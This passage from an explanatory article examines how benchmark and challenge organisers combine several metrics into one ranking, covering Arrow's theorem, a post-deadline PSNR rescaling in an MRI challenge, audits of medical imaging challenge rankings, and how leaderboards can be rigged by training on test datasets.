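With a weighted sum, the gap between two entries *i* and *j* is

$$T_i - T_j = \sum_k w_k\,(s_{ik} - s_{jk})$$

where *s* is an entry's score on metric *k* and *w* is that metric's weight. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 50 to everyone's score on one metric changes nothing. Multiplying a metric's scores by 100, for instance by measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres, has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 100.

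Differences in spread have a similar effect even when the units match. In the table, scores range over 59 points on metric 1 and 17 on metric 3, so equal weights give metric 1 about three and a half times as much influence. This is largely why X has the best mean.

Rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1 removes that imbalance, but it treats the range on every metric as equally important, even if one is mostly noise. It also makes the result depend on who enters. Suppose a fourth team scores 75 on metrics 1 and 5 and zero on the other three. Its zeros widen the ranges of metrics 2, 3 and 4, which shrinks Z's advantage there. X now beats Z by 0.89 to 0.76, although neither entry's original scores have changed.

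Organisers can avoid this by fixing the scale beforehand. The contest platform Zindi combines normalised metrics in a weighted average. *Introducing Multi-Metric Evaluation, or One Metric to Rule them All* (Zindi, 2025) explains that error measures such as squared error have no natural upper limit, so the platform uses the error of the starter notebook, a sample solution given to entrants, as the upper limit. Cutting the error by one unit is therefore worth a tenth of the scale if the notebook's error is 10, but a twentieth if it is 20, so the quality of the sample solution acts as a weight. The Virtual Cell Challenge also scaled scores against a baseline, and it had a separate prize based on seven metrics.

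### A metric rescaled after the deadline

The Ultra-Low-Field MRI Image Enhancement Challenge (ULF-EnC) shows how much a unit can matter. Researchers at Monash University in Australia ran it on the platform Synapse for MICCAI 2025, a medical imaging conference. Scanners with weak magnets are cheap and portable but produce poor images. The organisers' design document, *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Field MRI* (2025), asked for methods that make these images comparable with scans from standard machines. Teams received scans of 50 people from both kinds of scanner, and the published score was

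$$0.7\,\text{SSIM} + 0.1\,\text{PSNR} + 0.1\,(1-\text{MAE}) + 0.1\,(1-\text{NMSE})$$

SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns in two images and is at most 1. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses squared error in decibels, with higher values better. MAE (mean absolute error) and NMSE (normalised mean squared error) are both small fractions here. Good entries had a PSNR of about 30, much larger than the other three values, so SSIM may not dominate the combined score even though the weights suggest it does.

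*Enhancing Ultra-low-field MRI with Segmentation-guided Adversarial Learning* (Grover, Phair and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of this effect. The final method, which combined the outputs of two networks, scored 3.719 on the validation data, of which PSNR contributed 3.04. Only differences between scores affect a ranking, so the gap between methods is more informative than PSNR's share of the total. The combined method beat the better of its two networks by 0.091, and PSNR supplied about 94% of this gap and SSIM about 5%. A gain of one decibel in PSNR raised the score as much as a gain of 0.14 in SSIM.

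Teams responded to the published formula. Grover and colleagues, for example, included the challenge score in the training loss of one network. They also describe a side effect of the scoring. The weak scanner picks up almost no signal around the nose and mouth, but the reference scans show those areas. In several cases, models that estimated the missing areas but produced blurry images had a higher PSNR than models that produced sharper, more plausible brains, which they relate to Goodhart's law.

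After teams submitted their final software, the results announcement from ULF-EnC (2025) used PSNR divided by 32, which made each decibel worth one thirty-second of what it had been before. A participant whose team had officially won recalculated the leading places with the original formula. That team would have come second with 3.705, behind another prize-winning team with 3.718. The remaining prize-winner would have dropped out of the top three, and the team officially placed seventh would have come third with 3.700.

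*Augment to Augment* (Zimmermann, 2025) reports a final score of 0.779 for another entry, which placed fourth among 26 submissions from 18 teams. Its published test results give 3.670 under the original formula, so the seventh-place team would have overtaken this entry as well.

The organiser Islam (2025) wrote in a forum post that the weights had never changed and that early leaderboard scores above 3 came from a software bug. On this account, dividing by 32 kept PSNR at its intended 10%. Participants replied that the published formula did not include this division and that they had tuned their models to that formula. One compared the change to ranking marathon runners on their first hundred metres. Another said that PSNR had been reduced to "near-zero" weight.

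Neither description of the new weight is accurate. Under the revised formula, PSNR would still account for about 35% of the gap between the two methods of Grover and colleagues, and SSIM for about 55%. A weight of 10% is ambiguous unless organisers specify the range of scores it applies to. One participant objected that even a blank image has a PSNR above zero, so the useful range is narrower than 0 to 32. If realistic entries ran from 20 to 32 decibels, for example, mapping that range onto 0 to 1 would divide differences by 12 instead of 32, and PSNR would count 2.7 times as much as in the final results.

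Masking, which excludes the empty background from the calculation, also changed the size of each term. For the final method of Grover and colleagues, it raised PSNR from 23.4 to 30.4 and lowered SSIM from 0.83 to 0.71. In *Metric Clarification*, the organisers explained to Grover that empty background is easy to match on SSIM, while small errors there can lower PSNR. A participant recalled that the organisers had announced masking, but not the division by 32, by email during the contest.

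Recalculating the rankings probably understates the effect of the change, because teams had chosen what to submit before the formula changed. One participant had held back a model with better SSIM and slightly worse PSNR, and now asked to submit it. In *Feedback and a constructive proposal regarding the evaluation metric*, Morshuis called the timing "rather uncommon and unfair", although the new formula had helped Morshuis's own team. Morshuis suggested a separate track for each formula. In a later thread started by Islam (2025), another participant asked for an extra leaderboard without prizes.

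The organisers had a good reason to rescale PSNR, since it had a stated weight of 10% but accounted for about 94% of a gap. But the published formula was clear, and teams had acted on it. The challenge documentation had also promised public evaluation code. Releasing it before the final submissions would have exposed the discrepancy while teams could still respond.

### How a new entrant can reverse two others

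Mean rank can combine metrics with different units, such as decibels and metres, because it uses only each entry's position on each metric. However, adding a third entry can change the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three of five metrics and B beats A on the other two. A's mean rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A wins. Then a third entry, C, comes last on the three metrics where A leads and falls between B and A on the other two. A's mean rank rises to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now wins, although neither entry's scores have changed.

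| Entry | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Metric 4 | Metric 5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now ranks above A overall, although neither's scores have changed. Before C was added, A ranked one place below B on each metric where B did better. A now ranks two places below B on metrics 4 and 5, while B still ranks only one place below A on the metrics where A does better.

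Mean rank in effect uses the number of entries between two rivals to estimate how far apart they are. This is somewhat reasonable, since a gap containing many entries is more likely to be large. But the estimate depends on who enters, and a team could exploit this by submitting weak entries designed to fall between itself and a rival.

The same thing happens with real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used results from the evaluation suite HELM to rank language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ranked 15 models on world history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity, and Claude 3 Opus came third. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, and adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Similar reversals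 occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Many leaderboards use mean win rate, which is the share of other entries that an entry beats, averaged over metrics or tasks. When there are no ties, it gives the same order as mean rank, so the paradox applies to it too.

Pairwise majority avoids the paradox, because A still beats B by three metrics to two whatever C does. But its verdicts can form a circle. For questions on formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues compare three models:

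| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Any ranking of the three therefore places at least one model above another that beats it on two of the three metrics. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, though they counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle on any three of the six metrics.

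### Arrow's theorem, premise by premise

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these difficulties are unavoidable. The theorem concerns ways of combining voters' rankings of candidates, and it applies equally to metrics that rank entries. It starts from five requirements:

1. The scheme works for every possible combination of rankings on the metrics.
2. It always produces a complete and consistent ranking: if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
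3. If A is ahead of B on every metric, A finishes ahead of B.
4. The final order of A and B depends only on their order on each metric, and not on any third entry.
5. No single metric settles every comparison by itself.

With at least two metrics and three entries, no scheme based on rankings can meet all five.

A simpler version has a short proof. Suppose a scheme treats all metrics alike and all entries alike. By the fourth requirement, how it ranks two entries can then depend only on how many metrics each one leads. Suppose three metrics rank the entries A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A leads B on two metrics, B leads C on two, and C leads A on two. If leading on two of three metrics puts an entry ahead, the combined order is circular, and if it puts the entry behind, the circle is reversed.

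The only option left is to call every two-to-one split a tie. If the three metrics give the orders A-B-C, A-B-C and B-C-A, then A ties with both B and C, so B and C must also tie. But B leads C on all three metrics, so the third requirement puts B ahead, which is a contradiction. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it also covers schemes that weight metrics unequally, as long as no single metric always decides the ranking.

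Every practical scheme therefore gives something up:

| Scheme | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Mean rank or mean win rate | Independence from third entries |
| Pairwise majority | A consistent ranking, since circles can occur |
| Counting each entry's pairwise victories | Independence from third entries |
| Primary metric with tie-breakers | The rule that no single metric settles everything |
| Weighted sum or median of scores | Nothing on the list, because it uses more than rankings, but it needs comparable units |
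| Sum normalised by the range of entries | Comparable units are still an assumption, and third entries matter again |

Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that averaging scores can still come close to violating the fifth requirement. If scores on one task vary much more than scores on the others, that task can determine most of the ranking, as PSNR could in ULF-EnC.

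Challenge organisers may lose little by dropping the first requirement, because real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings. One helpful pattern is single-peakedness, where the entries can be arranged along a line so that, for each metric, scores get worse in both directions from the best entry. With an odd number of metrics, this guarantees that pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking. On MMLU questions about ageing, for example, an older GPT-4 model wrote the shortest answers, a newer one was the most accurate, and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. The three models still fit on such a line, with the older GPT-4 in the middle, and it beat each of the others on two of the three metrics.

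Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics on all 57 subjects. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The 93.7% is inflated because four of the six metrics were near-identical measures of accuracy. With one accuracy measure plus speed and brevity, the share was 80.8%. In another benchmark, which compared seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking for only 40 of 80 datasets.

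### How the schemes perform on real results

Arrow's theorem shows that a scheme must fail in some cases, but not how often. Pavao, Vaccaro and Guyon measured this in *Judging competitions and benchmarks* by repeatedly resampling the entries and tasks in five sets of results, one of them artificial, and recalculating the rankings. They checked whether each scheme's winner did well across tasks, whether its ranking predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation, and how much the ranking changed when the tasks or entries did.

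The mean and median were perfectly stable when entries changed, since an entry's mean does not depend on its rivals. But they were poor at choosing broadly strong winners and at predicting results on new tasks. Mean rank did better on everything except stability to changes in the entries. Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals an entry beats on a majority of tasks, did better still. So did the scheme that Pavao and colleagues recommend, relative difference, which averages

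$$\frac{u - v}{u + v}$$

over all tasks and rivals, where *u* is an entry's score and *v* the rival's. It was by far the most stable when tasks changed.

Part of that stability arises because, when higher scores are better, relative difference tends to rank entries with consistent scores higher, and this tendency persists as tasks are added or removed. The formula also needs scores with a meaningful zero, because adding 100 to every score on a task would reduce that task's influence even though the gaps between entries would stay the same.

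Another scheme in the comparison, the share of contests won, was very unstable when entries changed, even though it normally gives the same order as mean rank. The test method may explain this, because resampling creates exact copies of entries, which tie with each other, and this scheme counts a tie as a failure to win. Organisers who prevent duplicate entries might not see the problem.

Zhang and Hardt studied which benchmarks are most vulnerable to changes that should be irrelevant. They measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how differently its tasks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then searched for the irrelevant changes that would disrupt the overall ranking most. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models' scores on the task but keeps their order, so it amounts to lowering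 the task's weight.

The more diverse benchmarks were less stable. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, the search reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. On SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with a diversity of 0.13, it reversed 12%. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt kept the top fifth of models and searched for weaker ones to add. The correlation for these benchmarks was 0.61, and on more than half of them at least one model moved by half the length of the ranking or more.

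These cases are deliberately extreme, and ordinary changes would do less damage. The search could randomise 99% or more of a task's answers, which cuts the task's weight at least a hundredfold. Some trade-off between task variety and a stable ranking is also inevitable, because changing the weights can alter the ranking only when tasks disagree on the order. Gordienko and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that the conditions for a consistent ranking held more often when the metrics agreed more. Organisers who add tasks to cover more abilities should therefore expect the ranking to depend more on how they combine the scores.

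### How many datasets it takes to reach first place

The combination rule also affects how easily a developer can manipulate a leaderboard. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) assume that a model gets a perfect score on any test dataset it was trained on. They calculated the smallest number of test datasets a developer would have to train each model on to bring it to first place.

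The best strategy for raising the mean is to target the datasets where the model has the most to gain. Suppose a model's mean over 57 datasets is 5 percentage points below the leader's. It needs a total gain of 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 to catch up. If it scores 0.4 on its weakest datasets, it can gain up to 0.6 on each, so perfect scores on five of them would be enough.

Under mean win rate, a perfect score on a dataset counts no more than a narrow first place, so a few huge improvements help a model less. The table shows how many datasets the median model would need on two benchmarks. MMLU had 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, had 4,507.

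| Rule | MMLU (57 datasets) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The advantage of mean win rate is smaller among strong models, which have the best chance of reaching first place by cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place by cheating on five or fewer datasets under mean win rate, compared with 0.98% under the mean and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The calculation also overestimates how well cheating works, because leaked answers do not always give perfect scores and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks.

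Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of datasets under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with standard software.

Resistance to manipulation is only one consideration. HELM originally used mean win rate because its tasks had different metrics, which made averaging scores doubtful. In 2025, its new edition, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores because win rates depend on which models are included and can magnify small differences. Based on the evidence from these two benchmarks, the switch may also have made the ranking easier to manipulate.

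### Declining to rank

Organisers can also choose not to combine the metrics. One entry dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Organisers can remove all dominated entries and publish the rest unranked. This method requires no weights or common units, and a new entry can't reverse the order of two others, though it can eliminate any entry it dominates. The method doesn't produce the complete ranking that Arrow's theorem requires.

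The drawback is that many entries may remain. In the formal logic example, all three language models remain because each is best at something. Even a useless entry can remain. A diagnostic method that flags nobody has perfect specificity, so no method that raises a false alarm can dominate it.

The problem grows quickly with the number of metrics. If 20 entries had unrelated rankings on each metric, and we removed every entry that another beat on all of them, about 4 would remain on average with two metrics, 7 with three, and 14 with five. Real metrics usually partly agree, so fewer entries remain, but organisers tend to add metrics because they measure different things.

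Organisers can get a shorter list if they accept majority verdicts. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues suggest first looking for an entry that beats every other entry on a majority of metrics. If there is none, organisers should take the smallest group whose members all beat every entry outside it. In the benchmark with seven classifiers, 61 of the 80 datasets had a single classifier that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist of fewer than seven. To choose from a shortlist, they recommend using the priorities of the application, for example by taking the most accurate model.

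## Audits of medical imaging challenges: how metrics are chosen and how rankings shift

In theory, changing the metric or ranking scheme can change who wins a challenge. Whether it does in real challenges depends on how close the entries are and which schemes organisers use. Researchers in medical imaging have studied both by cataloguing the designs of past challenges and recalculating their rankings.

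### The 2018 audit of 150 challenges

Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, aimed to cover every biomedical image analysis challenge held up to the end of 2016. They searched the platforms Grand Challenge, DREAM and Kaggle and the websites of the field's main conferences. They left out 2017 because the paper on a challenge can appear more than a year after the contest. They found 150 challenges with 549 tasks. A task is a subproblem with its own results, so a challenge on abdominal scans might have one task for the liver and another for the kidneys. In 70% of the tasks, teams had to outline structures in images (segmentation).

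Two observers independently recorded up to 53 facts about each challenge, and a third settled disagreements. The median task reported 62% of these facts. Organisers nearly always named their metrics but seldom explained them:

| What organisers reported | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Metrics | 96% |
| Justification of the metrics | 23% |
| Method of computing ranks | 36% |
| Treatment of missing results | 18% |
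| Treatment of uncertainty | 7% |
| Statistical tests | 6% |

Some organisers may have had good reasons they didn't write down. The figure for computing ranks is also less alarming than it looks, because only 39% of tasks had a final ranking.

Organisers used 97 different metrics, with an average of three per task. About half of the metrics (51%) appeared in only one task, even after Maier-Hein and colleagues merged different names for the same metric. Segmentation tasks were more uniform, with 92% using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between outlined regions. But they still used 38 different metrics, a third of them only once, which makes it hard to compare results from similar challenges.

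Among the tasks with a final ranking, 57% ranked teams on a single metric. For tasks that combined several metrics, Maier-Hein and colleagues counted ten methods of arriving at the final rank. In 8% of these tasks, the organisers did not say which method they had used, so an outsider could not work out why the winner had won. Reinke and colleagues mention an analysis of 138 challenges in which the organisers of three had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in their rankings, which in effect doubled its weight.

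### Recalculating the rankings from 2015

Published results rarely include each method's score on each test case, and without those scores nobody can recalculate a ranking. Maier-Hein and colleagues therefore requested these scores from the organisers of all 14 segmentation challenges held in 2015, and 13 supplied them. They excluded tasks with fewer than three methods or only one test case, and one task whose organisers had argued against a metric in the study, which left 56 tasks. They started from the field's most common ranking scheme, which averages one metric over all test cases and then ranks the methods, and changed one choice at a time.

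The Hausdorff distance (HD) is the largest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. Its 95% variant (HD95) uses the 95th percentile of these distances, so it ignores the worst few points. If a method outlines an organ almost perfectly but also marks a speck of tissue 80 mm away, its HD is about 80 mm, while its HD95 might be 1 mm. In one of the 56 tasks, the method that ranked tenth and last on HD ranked first on HD95.

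That case is extreme, and the teams had not necessarily aimed at either metric. All the 2015 challenges used Dice, but only 38% of the tasks used HD and 8% used HD95. A team that expected HD to count could have added a simple step to delete isolated specks.

Organisers can aggregate a metric over cases with the mean or the median. Suppose one method has a Dice score of 0.95 on six scans and 0 on the other four, while a second has 0.85 on all ten. The first method ranks higher by median (0.95 to 0.85) but lower by mean (0.57 to 0.85). Organisers can also rank the methods on each case and then average the ranks, which ignores how far apart their scores are.

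To measure the effect of such changes, Maier-Hein and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same entries. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In one highlighted task, switching from mean to median gave a tau of 0.74 between the two rankings, so about 13% of the pairs of teams swapped places. In another, ranking the teams on each case before combining the results gave 0.85, or about 7% of pairs. Even a few swaps at the top can change the winner, and in some tasks almost every team changed rank.

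Rankings were less sensitive to changes in the test data when organisers calculated each algorithm's mean score first and then ranked the algorithms. This is a reason to prefer that scheme, but a median might still suit a clinic that reviews every outline by hand and can redo the occasional failure.

The "correct" outline is drawn by an expert, and experts draw differently, so a ranking can depend on who the annotator was. Four tasks had outlines from more than one annotator, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of annotators. Under Dice, the two annotators' outlines produced different rankings in 15% of the comparisons, and tau never fell below 0.78. Under HD, the rankings differed in 46% of the comparisons, and the lowest tau was −0.02, meaning that the two rankings were essentially unrelated. This evidence is limited because ten of the 13 comparisons come from a single task with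 five annotators.

Test sets were small, with a median of 20 cases across all the tasks in the audit. Maier-Hein and colleagues used bootstrapping to see how much the rankings depended on the particular cases. For a task with 20 cases, they would draw 20 at random with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the ranking. They did this 1,000 times for each task.

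| Result | Dice | HD | HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of annotators with different rankings | 15% | 46% | 62% |
| Tasks with a stable winner across redrawn test sets | 21% | 11% | 9% |

Even under Dice, only about a fifth of the tasks had a stable winner. In the median task, 15% of the losing teams came first in at least 1% of the draws. That threshold is low, however, and a winner that occasionally loses may still be the best choice. Removing single cases gave stronger evidence of instability. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could each be moved into first place by removing just one case.

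When a team submits nothing for a difficult scan, some organisers average its remaining scores, which lets teams game the metric by withholding bad results. For example, a method with a Dice score of 0.9 on 15 scans and 0.2 on five has a mean of 0.725, but its mean rises to 0.9 if the team withholds the five low-scoring results.

Maier-Hein and colleagues simulated this by deleting each method's results with a Dice score below 0.5, assuming that teams could recognise such failures by eye. Of the 419 methods that had not won, 25% would have taken first place. In 9% of the tasks, every participating team could have won this way. The simulation assumes that no rival does the same, and teams are not known to have done this in practice.

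Together, the experiments cover 56 tasks, but these come from at most 13 challenges in one year, and tasks in the same challenge often share teams and images. The percentages are therefore less precise than if they came from 56 independent contests. Maier-Hein and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a challenge's design can decide which method gets attention, and asked whether organisers should announce winners at all. Of the 295 people who answered their questionnaire, 92% agreed that challenge design should improve. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and professional contacts, so people with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

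### Reporting rules and later audits

The audit describes practice up to 2016, and several of its recommendations have since become routine. The MICCAI conference acted first, in 2018, by requiring people proposing a challenge to supply at least 90% of a list of 40 design details taken from the audit. The 16 proposals supplied a median of 100%. In the audit's preprint, *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), Maier-Hein and colleagues put the median for earlier tasks at 53%. Part of the improvement comes from the form itself, because it requires details that organisers might leave out of a paper.

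*BIAS* (2019), a reporting guideline, then turned the list into a checklist for organisers and journal editors. *Objective Surgical Skills Assessment and Tool Localization* (2022), the report on a MICCAI 2021 challenge, includes a design form of this kind. On the form, organisers describe how they compute ranks, say how they handle missing results and justify the ranking scheme, details that most earlier organisers had left out.

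A form can require organisers to give a reason, but it can't ensure that the reason is good or that they follow the plan. Maier-Hein and colleagues warned in 2018 that nobody was checking whether organisers followed their proposed designs. In 2025, the low-field MRI challenge ULF-EnC had a public design document, but its organisers still rescaled one metric after the final submissions.

*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) introduced challengeR, software that helps organisers test their rankings by automating bootstrapping and comparing ranking schemes. The organisers of *FUGC* (2026), a challenge on outlining the cervix, used it to choose their final ranking method. The analysis needs results, and organisers who run it on the final entries can see who would win under each scheme, so they should fix the rule for choosing a scheme beforehand.

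*TriALS* (2026), a challenge on outlining liver tumours, shows how practice has changed. Its organisers gave missing submissions the worst possible values, such as a Dice score of 0, so teams gained nothing by withholding bad results. Combining metrics remains difficult, however. The organisers ranked teams by mean rank over as many as 11 metrics. Three of these are distances between surfaces, and another, volumetric overlap error, is one minus intersection over union, so on any single scan it ranks entries exactly as Dice does. Because mean rank weights all metrics equally, an aspect of performance that several metrics measure counts several times.

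In the *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (2022), teams outlined the cochlea and a tumour near the inner ear, and their order was robust across several ranking methods. A ranking based on both Dice and a surface distance was more stable under bootstrapping than a ranking based on either alone.

Later audits confirm that how scores are averaged still matters. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) reanalysed ten methods that find instruments in surgical video, using 2,231 frames from ten operations. The ranking changed depending on whether the researchers summarised scores over frames, videos or phases of surgery. If every frame counts equally, a long operation has more influence than a short one.

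*MedSegBenchmarker* (2026) compares ways of averaging the Dice score. One pools the pixels of all images and calculates a single score, which gives large structures more weight. Another scores each image separately and takes the mean. On a set of colonoscopy images, switching between these methods changed the winner and the places of seven out of 11 models, although the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.95. On high-resolution heart images, the ranking was the same under both methods and under a third, which averages over classes.

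Close entries can also swap places by chance. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated this risk for MICCAI 2023 papers that ranked a best and a second-best method. The probability that the claimed lead was false exceeded 5% in more than 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. These figures include papers with a risk as low as 6%, so most of the claims could still be correct. But when the original lead could have been luck, a new winner after re-scoring is weak evidence that the metrics differ.

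All of these audits cover medical imaging, where test sets are often small and experts disagree about the right answer. In a challenge with tens of thousands of clearly labelled test cases, chance and the choice of annotator would matter much less, but a metric that doesn't fit the challenge's purpose would still be a problem.

### What winning teams did in 2021

If the metric influences who wins, we might expect successful teams to pay particular attention to it. In *Why is the winner the best?* (2023), Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues surveyed participants in all 80 competitions held at the 2021 MICCAI and ISBI imaging conferences. They counted each task with its own leaderboard as a competition, so the 80 competitions came from only 35 challenges.

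They asked teams to respond before learning their final places, so that success would not bias the answers. Where they could contact participants directly, a median of 72% replied. They analysed 249 responses, only 22 of them from winners. All were from MICCAI, because they had used the ISBI replies to improve the questionnaire.

| | Winners | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Determined to win | 64% | 40% |
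| Had enough time for development | 86% | 66% |
| Hours worked before deciding to submit | 120 | 56 |
| Share of development time spent analysing failures | 10% | 5% |

Winners were also more likely to combine several models. Another difference was whether teams considered the challenge's metrics when they tuned their models' settings, but the evidence for it is weak. Eisenmann and colleagues recorded more than 100 characteristics and tested each separately. Eight, including this one, differed between winners and others at the usual 5% significance level, but 100 tests of characteristics that made no difference would produce about five such results by chance. None of the eight remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

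In an analysis of several characteristics at once, attention to the metric distinguished the top 30% of teams from the rest, but only determination to win distinguished the winners. With so few winners, the study could easily have missed real effects. Attention to the metric was also too common to give most teams an edge. The accompanying white paper, *Biomedical image analysis competitions* (2022), reports that 71% of the teams using deep learning took the metrics into account during tuning. But only 15% of all respondents listed checking the challenge's design, including its metrics and ranking, among their main activities before deciding to submit.

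Eisenmann and colleagues also surveyed winners after the results were out and received 38 responses. Winners gave their highest ratings to analysing and handling failures, knowing the state of the art, and designing the method with the metrics in mind. These are the opinions of people who knew they had succeeded, and losing teams might have recommended the same things.

Organisers of 54 competitions thought that 43% of the winning methods exceeded the state of the art, but that only 11% of the competitions had solved the underlying problem. Some reported that pixel-level accuracy had improved substantially while performance on whole cases or objects, which usually matters more to doctors, had not. Eisenmann and colleagues interpret the field's efforts as largely "an overfitting to the current metrics". The survey is consistent with that reading but can't establish it, because it includes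 no comparison with teams that worked towards a different metric.

### RankInsight and the case of thin vessels

*Auditing Significance, Metric Choice, and Demographic Fairness in Medical AI Challenges* (Lubonja, Bassi and colleagues, 2025) presents RankInsight, a toolkit for examining whether a ranking reflects real differences between methods and how it changes with the metric. The researchers applied it to 19 methods from Touchstone, a challenge on outlining organs, using scans from the public dataset TotalSegmentator.

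Lubonja and colleagues first compared every pair of methods with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between two methods' scores on each scan, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether those favouring one method outweigh the rest by more than chance would explain. Nineteen methods form 171 pairs, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests.

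The tests distinguished between families of methods better than between individual entries. Nearly all variants of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation framework, beat the methods from other families with high confidence. Within the nnU-Net family, ten comparisons were inconclusive, including some among the top three. The leaderboard was therefore a reliable guide to which framework to use, but not to which version of it. Lubonja and colleagues discarded missing predictions before averaging, which the 2018 audit had shown to be open to manipulation, though they do not suggest that any team exploited this.

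They then recalculated the ranking using Dice for solid organs such as the liver and normalised surface distance (NSD) for thin or tubular structures. NSD is the share of the two outlines that lies within a set tolerance of each other. The new ranking reversed the order of the top four models according to their abstract, or the top five according to their main text.

Such a reversal is likely for a thin vessel because nearly all of it lies close to its boundary. Suppose a vessel in an image is 4 pixels wide and 100 long. One method traces its full length but draws it one pixel too thick on each side. Another gets the width right but misses the last fifth. The table gives the scores for both methods, and for the same two errors on a square organ 100 pixels wide. NSD is calculated with a tolerance of one pixel.

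| Structure | Error | Dice | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel | One pixel too thick on each side | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Vessel | Last fifth missing | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Organ | One pixel too wide on each side | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Organ | Last fifth missing | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Both metrics rank the method with the slightly too wide outline higher on the organ, but only NSD does so on the vessel. The extra pixels increase the vessel's area by half, which lowers the Dice score sharply, but they all fall within the tolerance for NSD. A surgeon who needs to know where a vessel runs would choose the complete tracing, which NSD ranks higher. A doctor measuring how far a vessel has narrowed might need the correct width, and would have to set a much smaller tolerance or use a different metric.

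The reversal that Lubonja and colleagues report could reflect the anatomy as well as the metric, because their Dice average covers solid organs and their NSD average covers tubular ones. A model that is better on livers and worse on vessels could drop in the second ranking even if both rankings used Dice. The leading models were also the hardest to separate with significance tests, so some of the swaps may be noise. In the overall score, which combines the two averages, the same group stayed at the top but in a different order. Scoring the same vessels with both metrics and testing the differences for significance would show how much of the reversal comes from the metric.

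An average over patients can also hide differences between groups. On a private dataset from Johns Hopkins Hospital, Lubonja and colleagues searched for the largest performance gap between groups defined by sex and race, and found it between Asian men and African American women. For the four models that performed least evenly across groups, the mean NSD of these two groups differed by 0.07 to 0.12. Choosing the largest of many gaps tends to exaggerate its size, but the comparison still revealed unevenness that the leaderboard did not show. None of the top five models was among the most even, and SAM-Adapter, which was among the most even, performed worst of all the models.

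## Re-scoring experiments: the same predictions under different metrics

In a re-scoring experiment, researchers keep a set of predictions fixed, change one part of the scoring, and record how far each method moves in the ranking. Because the models, training data and test cases stay the same, any movement comes from the scoring. In the audits of medical imaging challenges, the predictions were outlines of organs and tumours.

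A method's rank can change under a new metric for two reasons. The new metric may measure a different ability, or the methods may be so close that their order depends on which test cases happened to be chosen. Researchers can distinguish the two by resampling the test cases many times and ranking the methods under both metrics each time. If one method leads on the old metric and another leads on the new one in nearly every sample, the metrics favour different methods. If the leader on each metric keeps changing, the reversal is probably noise. A quicker check is to compare the winning margin with the effect of a single test case.

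Re-scoring doesn't account for how teams would have adapted to the new metric, so a method that falls in the ranking might still have won if its developers had optimized for that metric.

### Deep learning against the average cell

Biologists can measure a cell's gene expression, the amount of RNA it makes from each of thousands of genes. In a perturbation experiment, they raise or lower the activity of one or two genes and record how the expression of the others changes. Models that predict these changes could replace some laboratory work. Several groups have built foundation models for this purpose, which are large neural networks first trained on data from millions of cells. Entrants in the Virtual Cell Challenge work on the same kind of prediction.

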